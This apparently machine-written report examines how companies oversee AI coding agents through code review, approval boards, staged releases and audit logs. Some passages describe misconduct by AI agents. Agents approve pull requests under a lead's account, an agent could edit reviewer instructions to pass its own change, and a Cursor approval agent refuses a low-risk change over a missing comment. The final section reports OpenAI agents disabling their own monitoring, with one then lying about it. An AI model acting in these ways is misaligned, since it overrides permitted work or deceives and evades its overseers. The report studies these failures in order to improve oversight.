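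GitHub has a stricter rule for its own agent. When a repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells a developer who has assigned a task to Copilot, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count", so another reviewer must approve it. This prevents the problem described in the section on code review, where the developer who requested a change counts as its independent reviewer. But GitHub can apply the rule only when it can tell that an agent did the work and who requested it. It could not have done so at Bashi, where the agents' pull requests appeared under people's names.

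SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting the software supply chain, has the most demanding requirement. At its highest level, two trusted persons, whom SLSA defines as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They must review the final revision, including anything added during the review. The uploader can be one of the two, but the reviewer must be someone else.

Under this definition, one colleague's review is enough if the engineer who runs the agent counts as the uploader. If the agent uploads the change under its own account, the uploader is not a trusted person, so two people have to review the change. In a three-person team like Bashi's, that would involve most of the team in every agent-written change. Companies may therefore be tempted to keep agents on people's accounts, which would avoid a second review but hide who did the work.

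SLSA lets a company exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that proposes library updates, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent would have difficulty meeting that condition, because its behavior depends on what one developer types. SLSA also requires companies to enforce a control continuously. If a company switches the control off, even for one merge, it must start its claim again from a later revision. By that standard, Bashi's ten-second change on September 29 would have ended any earlier claim.

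Bashi might have been able to manage a real second approval. Agent sessions approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests through the lead's account in 15 weekdays, or about six a day. If each review took ten minutes, Manji could have done them in about an hour a day. Ten minutes would not be enough to understand every large change, but the review would establish that a person had looked at it and made a decision.

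Manji has not yet tested the main remedies. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account and the stack branches were still unprotected. Manji planned to introduce approvals from human code owners and separate identities for agents before the audit. According to Manji, another project moved its agent to a separate identity in October after finding the same problem.

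### When an AI reviewer's approval counts

Some companies may decide that they don't need a human approver for every change. Since September 1, 2026, GitHub has let Copilot's reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for an organization or a single repository, unless the enterprise's administrators have kept it off for the whole company. They can also limit Copilot to approving certain files. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, as it does a person's, if somebody later adds code.

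Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Neither announcement mentions an exception that would stop Copilot's reviewer from approving the coding agent's work. A company that turns on both features should therefore test whether a change written by the coding agent and approved by the reviewer can reach main with no person involved.

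When Copilot approves a change from its own account, the record at least shows who gave the approval. The company has chosen to accept such approvals, and anyone can count how many merges relied on them. At Bashi, nobody could tell from GitHub alone which approvals had come from agents.

Copilot's reviewer is not fully independent of the agent that wrote the code, even though it has a separate account. It takes its instructions from files in the repository and, according to GitHub, reads the versions on the branch under review, which developers find convenient for testing new instructions. The agent can therefore edit the instructions for reviewing its own change, for example to tell the reviewer that an unusual pattern is intentional. A company that counts Copilot's approvals should require a person to approve any pull request that changes the instruction files.

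Other vendors are moving in the same direction. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, describes an approval agent that rated a change as low risk and confirmed that the automated check had passed. The agent still refused to approve the change because the pull request lacked a comment it expected, so the refusal was cautious but unrelated to the code.

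At Anthropic, code owners must approve changes to critical areas of Claude Code, including the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), according to AI Engineer (2026). But Willison, who discussed the tool with its developers, reports that they increasingly rely on automated review for its "outer layers". Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, according to Manji. This division seems sensible because an AI reviewer can find faults without having the power to approve changes.

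### Whether two agents are two parties

Two agents do not count as separate parties for preventing fraud if one person controls both. A dishonest engineer can ask one agent to write a backdoor and the other to approve it, without an accomplice. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of a willing pair from one in 40,000 back to one in 200. An outside attacker may also need to compromise only one source of information, because instructions planted in a project file can reach both agents.

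Like any second control, an agent reviewer catches fewer honest errors the more its failures overlap with those of the agent that wrote the code. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. A reviewer that misses 20% of those flaws lets 4 through. If it misses 60% because it tends to misunderstand the same things as the authoring agent, it lets 12 through. These rates are invented, but they show why a reviewer's score on ordinary bugs may not predict how well it reviews another agent's work.

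Recent measurements suggest that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and the agreement was higher between more accurate models. In one collection, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the study identified no public link between them. Choosing a reviewer model from another vendor therefore doesn't guarantee an independent review.

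*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A company might therefore do better by letting any one reviewer block a change than by counting votes, though it would get more false alarms.

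Asking the same model again is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models repeatedly estimated unknown quantities. Averaging each model's answers to a question reduced the random error, but not the error that recurred in every answer. These recurring errors had a correlation of about 0.64 to 0.67 between models, on the measures least affected by outliers. The errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family.

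But the overlap varies widely between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. Among four pairs it compared on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A company that relies on agents to check each other could gain a lot by measuring the overlap for several pairs before choosing one.

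None of these studies tested code review. Spotting a mistake in finished code may be easier than avoiding it while writing, and a reviewer can run tests, whereas the models in these studies mostly answered isolated questions. The results are a good reason to doubt that two agents fail independently, but they don't show how often the reviewer in any particular pair would catch the other agent's mistakes.

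Both of Bashi's engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them, such as real data or boundary values. They found little value in reviews that only repeated what the automated pipeline had already checked. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the pipeline had reported a pass. Their experience suggests that any second review is more independent when it includes this kind of testing. An AI reviewer with its own test data and a fresh environment would similarly have a better chance of finding what the author missed than one that reads the same files and the author's description.

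A company can measure the overlap directly by collecting flaws its coding agent has introduced and submitting them to the reviewing agent as new pull requests. If the reviewer catches 80% of flaws written by people but only 40% of those written by the coding agent, the company should use the 40% figure when deciding which changes can go without a human approver.

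## Release approval by managers and boards

Once the invoice fix is in the shared branch, the payments company may require one more approval before releasing it to customers. This approval usually comes from a manager or board outside the team, who often haven't read the code. Research on human software teams has found little evidence that such approvals prevent failures, but there is still a good case for requiring them when a change can't be undone.

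### What a change advisory board decides

A change advisory board meets regularly, often once a week, to approve changes to a company's live systems. Its members usually come from operations, security, customer support and the business units that depend on those systems. Some companies leave the decision to one senior manager.

The board reviews a change request, a form in which the team describes the change and the systems it affects, rates the risk, summarizes the test results, proposes a release time and explains how to undo the change. For the invoice fix, the team might write that it corrects rounding in one function, is low-risk, passed every test and can be reversed by reinstalling the previous version. The board then approves, rejects or postpones the request, or asks for more information.

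A board is independent and can stop a release, but its members usually know much less about the code than the team does. DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Board members may know other things that the team doesn't, for example that another team is moving the billing database that weekend. In the invoice example, a board might sensibly delay the release until the month-end invoices have gone out, but it couldn't learn from the form that the testing library had stolen a password.

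### What surveys of software teams found

The best-known evidence comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers. Respondents described how their organization approved changes and how their team performed on four measures: how often it released software, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly it restored service after a failure, and what share of its releases caused problems. DORA used the answers to sort teams into four performance levels.

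DORA found that respondents whose organization required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate and found no evidence that it was. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by DORA's founders, likewise found that external approval was associated with slower delivery and had no correlation with the failure rate. Johnston (2021) quotes the book at length in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*.

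DORA's explanation is that approval causes delays, which lead teams to release more changes at once. Suppose the payments company makes 15 changes a day, and one change in 200 breaks something. About 7% of its releases will fail if it releases daily, compared with about 31% if it waits for a weekly board meeting and releases 75 changes at once.

The company ships about three faulty changes every eight weeks either way, so part of the higher failure rate comes from counting failures per release. But large releases also cause real problems when they fail, because engineers have to look for the fault among 75 changes instead of 15, and undoing the release also removes the changes that worked. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation.

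The survey can't establish that boards cause poor performance. Companies may create boards because they have had outages. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse. DORA attributes this partly to heavy approval processes and partly to systems so closely connected that a change in one affects others. Those systems could cause failures with or without a board. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates.

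The 2.6 figure is also easy to misread, because two of the four performance measures are about speed. An approval step that delayed every release and had no effect on failures would still push teams toward the lowest level. The result on failure rates is more relevant to oversight, but a survey that finds no benefit doesn't prove that no board provides one. DORA's claim that adding approvals will "make things worse" therefore goes further than its evidence. A company could test whether its board reduces failures by letting randomly chosen changes skip it and comparing the failure rates of the two groups.

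### A million changes at British financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, examined records of actual changes. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers about a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the failure rates:

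| Type of change | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) interprets the approval figures as showing a tendency to rubber-stamp. It adds that most respondents were confident that they could assess risks, a confidence the FCA's wider findings did not appear to support.

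Firms send their riskiest changes to the board, so the failure rates don't show that board review is useless. Without any review, major changes might have failed at 6%, or at the same 3.8%. The approval rate doesn't show whether review helps, since even a board that foresaw every failure would approve about 96% of major changes.

The figures are consistent with a very wide range of catch rates. Suppose a board receives 1,000 major changes and rejects 90, and 3.8% of the other 910, or about 35, fail. If all 90 rejected changes would also have failed, the board caught 72% of the bad changes. If it chose the 90 at random, it caught about 9%. A board that never rejects a change catches no bad ones that way, but its questions may still lead a team to fix or postpone a change before the vote.

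A board's workload is another reason to doubt that it examines changes closely. The 3.8% represents 2,600 incidents, which implies about 68,000 major changes. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the average firm made 35,000 changes of all types that year, so the sample had fewer than 30 firms. If boards saw every major change, each board would have had to decide on roughly ten every working day.

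Firms may make emergency changes without the usual rigorous assurance (HSF Kramer, 2021), yet these changes failed slightly less often than the average change. One possible reason is that people are more careful in an emergency. The FCA also suggests that an incident may already have been open, so a failed fix might not have counted as a new incident.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the FCA proposed a more favorable interpretation of the boards' approval rates. Boards may act as "flight control", deciding when each change can go ahead without checking whether it is sound. This can be useful because a board with members from across the company is well placed to notice when two projects conflict, and Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) report that dependence on other projects was the most consistent threat to a successful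 change.

The review also offers some support for formal governance. Firms whose governance had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements. Governance here includes much more than a board, and long-standing arrangements may simply be a sign of a stable company. Still, the finding is a reason not to replace a familiar process after every incident.

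### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, on March 5, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document for a March 10 meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

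The newspaper also reported a new approval rule. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

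Amazon tightened its rules for critical systems. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that temporary safety practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. NDTV reported that this 90-day "reset" applied to about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review any change to these systems.

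This rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change in those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Engineers who used AI on those systems would still have faced a new requirement, so the denial is true only in a narrow sense. Selecting changes by system was also more practical than selecting them by AI use. Amazon was urging its developers to use its coding agent, so a rule for AI-assisted changes could have covered most of the company's code, and someone would have had to decide which changes qualified.

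If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a review of AI-written code would not have prevented it, because there was no such code to review. A second person might have questioned the engineer's plan, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Since Amazon partly blamed its own systems for letting the error spread, better limits on how far errors can spread would address the problem more directly than requiring another approval.

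Nobody appears to have published results from the 90 days. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon later revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer had argued that human approval of AI actions breaks down because people are inconsistent. That argument is about repeated approvals in general and doesn't show whether the two-person rule worked.

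A fall in outages after March would have been weak evidence that the new rule worked. Companies tend to introduce rules after an unusually bad week, and an ordinary week usually follows whatever they do. If the website normally had one serious incident every two weeks, Amazon could expect six or seven in the next 90 days, compared with about 51 at the bad week's rate. Even a useless rule would therefore have looked very successful.

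### More changes and nobody to question

Agents greatly increase the board's workload. At 60 changes a day, the payments company would produce 300 between weekly meetings, and reviewing each for five minutes would take 25 hours. If the board instead approved all 300 as one release, and one change in 200 were still faulty, about 78% of releases would contain a fault. Daily releases of 60 changes would lower that to about 26%.

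Boards also depend on asking questions. A member who doubts the risk rating can ask the author which other programs use the rounding function and get a sense of whether the author has checked. If an agent wrote the change, the developer who requested it may not know the answer, as in code review. An agent can produce a thorough-looking change request in seconds, so a carefully completed form no longer suggests that somebody spent time thinking about the risks.

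The FCA and DORA studied teams before coding agents were in use, so their figures can't be applied directly to agents. Approvers' distance from the code is probably still a problem, and it may get worse if the team itself hasn't read the change closely. A board could be more useful for coordination than before, since agents working for different teams may change connected systems on the same day.

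Companies are nonetheless likely to respond to agents' mistakes by adding approvals. A manager can announce a sign-off rule on the day of an outage, while engineers may need months to limit what a tool can do. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro incident, and the two-person rule followed in March. DORA describes a vicious cycle in which each incident leads to more approvals, then slower and larger releases, and then more incidents.

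Amazon responded differently to an earlier human error. In February 2017, an engineer removing a few servers from its S3 storage service mistyped part of a command and removed far more, which took down many websites for about three hours. According to Lee (2026), in *5 lessons from Amazon's S3 cloud blunder*, the engineer was authorized and following an established procedure, so a manager would probably have approved the work. Amazon said it would fix the tool, which had let the engineer remove too much capacity too quickly. A limit on such removals works equally well when an agent enters the command.

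### Approval by level of risk

Instead of sending every change through the same approval, a company can set the requirements according to how much harm a change could do and whether anyone could reverse it. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake because it leaves people less time for the ones that need concentration. The payments company could use three levels:

| Level | Example | Approval | Release |
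|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | New wording in a help page | Automated tests | In stages, with automatic rollback |
| Sensitive | A new rounding function | Tests, and a person who knows the code | In smaller stages, comparing new totals with old ones |
| Irreversible | Permanent deletion of old invoices | Tests, and a named person outside the team | After a rehearsal on a copy and a check of the backup |

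As with choosing which changes people read, the release pipeline should assign the level based on the files and systems a change touches. It should also assess connected changes together, because an agent may split a risky change into several that look harmless on their own.

In a **staged rollout**, the company releases the new version to a small share of customers and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. **Rollback** means returning to the previous version. Suppose the company issues 100,000 invoices a day, and a new rounding function gets one total in 50 wrong. If 1% of invoices use the new version on the first day, about 20 will be wrong, compared with 2,000 if all of them used it. A program that calculates each total with both versions would detect the difference almost immediately and could roll back the release without waiting for a person.

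This method is less effective for rare faults. If the function gets only one total in 10,000 wrong, the first day's 1,000 invoices have less than a 10% chance of including a wrong total. A fault may also appear only under conditions that the early stages don't produce. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft installed on its gateway servers in July 2026. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and it ran worldwide for over three months before causing an outage in November. A slower rollout might not have revealed the bug unless that type of load had occurred during one of the stages.

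The FCA's findings support this approach. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, and 78% of the firms that released at least weekly had mostly or fully automated deployment. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also links effective change management to automated testing and less manual approval, though Puppet sells automation software.

These findings, like the evidence against boards, are only correlations. Moyle and colleagues point out that frequent releases tend to accompany newer technology, so it is unclear how much the release schedule itself contributes. Many firms would also have to change a lot before they could release frequently. Morgan Lewis (2021) reports that most firms in the FCA's review released changes to their core systems between once a month and once a quarter.

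The argument for automated release is even stronger for agents than for people. Tests and staged rollouts can handle 60 changes a day without fatigue, and they measure what the software does, whereas a board reads a description of it. The share of faults they catch depends on what the tests and monitors are designed to detect, and the company can measure that share by planting faults.

### Human approval for changes nobody can undo

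Rollback restores the old program, but it doesn't recover deleted records, recall a payment or make a leaked customer list private again. A staged rollout can limit how many customers are affected, but those in the first stage still bear the full harm. The company has to catch such mistakes before release, and a person may notice something that no test covers, such as a legal duty to keep the records.

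Irreversible changes are also uncommon at most companies, so an approver can spend an hour on each one. This avoids much of the fatigue that made people bad at answering frequent permission prompts. It also weakens DORA's objection about delay, because holding back one deletion doesn't delay the other 300 changes that week.

The value of approval depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose an approver catches 30% of bad changes. If a deletion has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $20,000 and approval saves $6,000 on average. If a routine change has a 0.5% chance of causing $2,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 and approval saves $3 on average, much less than the approver's time costs. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large with any realistic ones.

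Some of these decisions are also more about business than code. The payments company may have to choose between deleting customer data by a legal deadline and waiting another week to make sure the deletion is correct. DORA opposes board approval of individual changes but still wants boards to weigh in on decisions that trade speed against business risk. Someone with authority to accept that risk should decide, and neither an agent nor its developer usually has that authority.

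There is little direct evidence that human approval of irreversible changes works. An approver who sees only "clean up old invoices" knows no more about what will be deleted than a developer who sees only "make clean". The approver should see the number of records the operation will delete, a sample of them, the result of a trial run on a copy of the data, and proof that somebody has successfully restored the backup. They should also have enough time to refuse without delaying a release others are waiting for.

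The company can make fewer changes irreversible by adding a delay, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. It could hide old invoices for 30 days before erasing them, which would give customers and staff time to notice a mistake. For changes that are still irreversible, the agent should not have permission to act until the approver grants it, and the grant should cover only the records the approver saw. If the agent's credentials already allow the deletion, it can delete the records without approval, even if a written rule forbids it.

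## What logs and audits can prove

An audit of the invoice fix comes too late to prevent harm from that change. It can lead the company to repair a weak control, but only if the records show how well the control worked, not just that somebody completed each step.

### What auditors ask for

The payments company could face three sets of requirements. Business customers may want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies if the company is listed in the United States. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalog of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt.

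**SOC 2** uses criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorize, document, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. The criteria come with "points of focus", such as having a process to approve changes before implementation and another for emergency changes. None of the points under CC8.1 in the version the AICPA (2022) sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission calls for a second person. The points are optional, according to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020).

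Manji notes that CC8.1 doesn't prescribe two-person review. Bashi chose to offer approval from a second account as evidence, and its auditor would test Bashi against that rule. Another company could declare that an AI reviewer approves routine changes and might still satisfy the criterion.

Audit firms describe the AICPA's 2022 revision of the points of focus differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes it as emphasizing that nobody can approve or test their own work. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two new points on change management, about software patches and resilience, and doesn't mention separation of duties there. Criterion CC6.3, on access rights, does mention separation of duties, but Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details* shows that it only requires companies to give it "consideration".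 Two auditors could therefore ask the same company for different evidence, so the company should settle what evidence it needs before the audit period begins.

A customer should also check which type of report it receives. A type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period and describes the auditor's tests and results.

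Section 404 of the **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion. Software calculates the reported numbers, so if the rounding function affects revenue, the auditor needs evidence that nobody changed it without authority. Auditors therefore test general IT controls, mainly those over who can access programs and data and how program changes reach production. When these controls work and a calculation hasn't changed, the PCAOB's standard lets the auditor rely on an earlier test of it. If an agent can change the function without real approval, the auditor has less reason to rely on that test.

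**NIST's catalog**, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has separate controls for the duties this report has discussed:

| Control | What it requires | Two-person review of every change? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need different people, and set access to match | Only if the organization lists it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | No |
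| CM-3, change control | Review proposed changes for security effects, approve or reject them, and keep records | It requires a review and a decision but sets no number of people |

AC-6 applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which includes coding agents. According to Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, AC-5 applies to individuals, so a company has to decide for itself whether an agent can fill one of the roles that AC-5 separates.

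Satisfying one framework doesn't prove that a company satisfies another. The AICPA's comparison links its criteria to NIST's controls in 385 places. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* used three independent ratings by AI models and kept 135 of those links. A vendor's claim that its SOC 2 report "maps to NIST" could be based on either list.

### What standards bodies say about agents

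The AICPA's 2022 guidance encourages companies to consider service accounts alongside employees' accounts, according to EY, so an auditor could test a coding agent that has its own account the same way as other software. Neither the guidance nor the AICPA's criteria mentions coding agents.

NIST's last update to its catalog, in August 2025, added three controls, none of them specific to agents. That month NIST also proposed tailored sets of controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how organizations could identify and authorize agents. These proposals show where NIST sees gaps, but auditors can't test an organization's controls against a concept paper.

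In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a report on managing the risks of agents, as a companion to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The report's ten principles include least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. These closely resemble the older controls, which suggests that companies don't need an entirely new framework. Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others, and their report doesn't offer companies a certificate.

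Manji proposes that companies disclose agent-submitted approvals in the description they give the auditor, along with a record showing that a person with authority owned each decision. No auditor has yet tested this proposal at Bashi. It seems a reasonable minimum, because customers who read "a second engineer approves every change" will assume an engineer made the decision.

### What a sample can find

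At 60 changes per working day, the payments company makes about 15,000 changes a year. An auditor usually tests a sample, often 25 to 60 items for a control that operates many times a day. If the auditor chooses at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

chance = 1 − (1 − v × d)ⁿ

The probability that a random sample of changes includes at least one visible violation is 1 − (1 − vd)ⁿ, where v is the share of changes that broke the rule, d is the share of those violations that are visible in the records, and n is the sample size. If 5% of changes visibly broke the rule, a sample of 25 would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

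| Changes that broke the rule | Violations visible in the records | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 72% | 95% |
| 1% | All | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | One in five | 22% | 45% |
| 27% | None | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample helps auditors find rare violations, but not violations that leave no trace in the records. Openlane gives the example of an auditor who requests ten access forms and finds that one lacks a manager's signature. If the manager had signed every form without reading it, the auditor would have found nothing wrong, even after examining all the forms the company had.

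The bottom row uses the share of Bashi's merges that were approved only by agent sessions using the lead's account. A random sample of 25 would include about seven of these, and all of them would pass. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look.

A clean sample also proves less than people may assume. If none of 25 sampled changes visibly broke the rule, the true rate of visible violations could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. For a clean sample of 60, the limit is about 5%, which would be 750 such violations a year at 15,000 changes a year.

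Sampling is especially poor at finding a short lapse. If a faulty script wrongly passed four changes during the year, as happened at Bashi, a random sample of 60 would have about a 1.6% chance of including any of them. Sampling also depends on a complete list of changes. An agent that changes a production setting directly creates no pull request, so an auditor sampling from a list of pull requests could not select that change.

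### Why organizations keep controls that do little

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders expect them. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, an organization may keep it officially, let staff work differently, and avoid inspecting the difference closely, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A software startup has a motive to do this, since a sale may depend on having a SOC 2 report but not on how carefully anyone read the invoice fix.

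Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how US employers responded to civil rights laws that did not clearly define compliance. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed commitment whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such offices and rules as evidence of compliance. CC8.1 leaves similar room for interpretation. If most companies offer an approval from another account as evidence and auditors accept it, everyone may come to treat it as what the criterion requires.

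*The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) argues that auditors often examine an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself, which encourages the organization to produce whatever is easy to audit. An approval record shows who approved a change and when, but little about whether the reviewer understood it. The change-management questions in *SOC 2 Academy*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, mostly concern whether a company has a process in place. Those are sensible opening questions, but a company could answer yes to all of them without having stopped a bad change. Coding agents make it even easier to produce good records without careful checking, because they can write a convincing review as quickly as they can fill in a change request.

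These theories explain how empty controls can arise, but they don't show that any particular control is empty. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programs at 708 US workplaces. Workplaces that made particular people or committees responsible for results later had broader gains in management diversity, while training and performance evaluations had little effect. A formal structure can therefore change behavior. A company may do better to make someone responsible for the share of bad changes caught than for the share of changes with approvals.

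### Whether audits improve outcomes

Research on IT controls suggests that outside requirements may help. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Kwon and Johnson compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that had not. The standards included security requirements. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, though the improvement didn't continue the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders, who often have valid access and can leave normal-looking records.

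*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea of symbolic adoption more directly, using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Using more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and the technology was less effective in hospitals that the model classified as symbolic adopters. But the researchers inferred that classification from traits such as a hospital's size, age and ownership, and didn't observe whether staff ignored the controls. Some other feature of those hospitals might therefore explain the result.

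*The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems* (Li, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that companies reporting material weaknesses in IT controls under Sarbanes-Oxley issued less accurate financial forecasts than companies with effective controls. This suggests that Sarbanes-Oxley assessments detect real problems. It can't show that the assessments improved the forecasts, because poorly run companies may have both weak controls and bad forecasts.

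The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some factories under a different system. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

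A company that wants a SOC 2 report also chooses and pays its auditor. Accountants are bound by professional rules and have reputations to protect, so the Gujarat results may not carry over in full. Still, the experiment shows that auditing can change what an organization does when the auditor has reason to be accurate and somebody checks the measurements. A reviewer's attention is harder to measure again than emissions, which is one reason to test reviewers with flaws the company has planted.

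### What agent logs record and omit

An auditor usually needs several sources to find out what an agent did. Anthropic's Compliance API lets Claude Enterprise customers retrieve activity events, chats, file contents and audit events. But emi (2026), in *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*, warns that the API doesn't record every tool run, local file access or command in Claude Code. After a deletion, the company might see that a developer was using Claude that day but not find the command that caused the damage.

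emi recommends adding logs from the device and network, and usage data that Claude Code can send through OpenTelemetry, a common format for reporting what software is doing. Each source answers a different part of the question:

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out | Whether the agent can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's local transcript | Requests, commands and their results | What a person read or decided | Yes, if it can write to the developer's home folder |
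| Claude Compliance API | Activity across a Claude organization | Some of Claude Code's tool runs and commands | Not by editing files on the laptop |
| OpenTelemetry data in a company's own store | Events that the client sends | Events that the client doesn't send, and details the company hasn't enabled | Depends on the agent's access to the store and the client's settings |
| GitHub's pull request history | Accounts, revisions, approvals and times | Whether a person or an agent decided | It can add entries through any account it uses |
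| A database server's log | Commands the server received | Why the agent sent them | Only with administrative access to the log |

The records also last for different lengths of time. Claude Code's local transcripts have a 30-day limit, so if a type 2 audit covers twelve months, those from the first eleven may be gone before the auditor asks for them. GitHub keeps most audit-log events for 180 days but keeps records of git activity, such as code downloads and pushes, for only seven days. A company that needs older evidence has to copy it elsewhere before it expires.

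Some customers can't retrieve all the records their supplier collects. Bashi's GitHub plan didn't include programmatic access to the organization's audit log. Manji had to reconstruct earlier changes to branch protection from agent transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write. GitHub could show the current protection settings but not those in place on the day of a particular merge.

An accurate record of a passed check can mislead an auditor who doesn't know what the check covered. At Bashi, the required check was called "test" throughout the study, but on October 7 the team changed which jobs had to finish before it could pass. The next day the team added a data-access test that ran only after a merge. An auditor who sees that "test" passed also needs the list of jobs it covered at the time.

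Vendors' monitoring may give companies some help. OpenAI monitors some requests from customers' agents for signs of misaligned behavior and can alert the company. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before anyone learns of a problem, and stopping the agent then doesn't undo it. Coverage also depends on how the company's software connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitoring to requests through its Chat Completions interface, and for some other requests it can send an alert but doesn't automatically stop the conversation.

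### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitoring. An agent that has the access to disable a log may therefore do so during ordinary work, and a company can't rely on the agent to report it.

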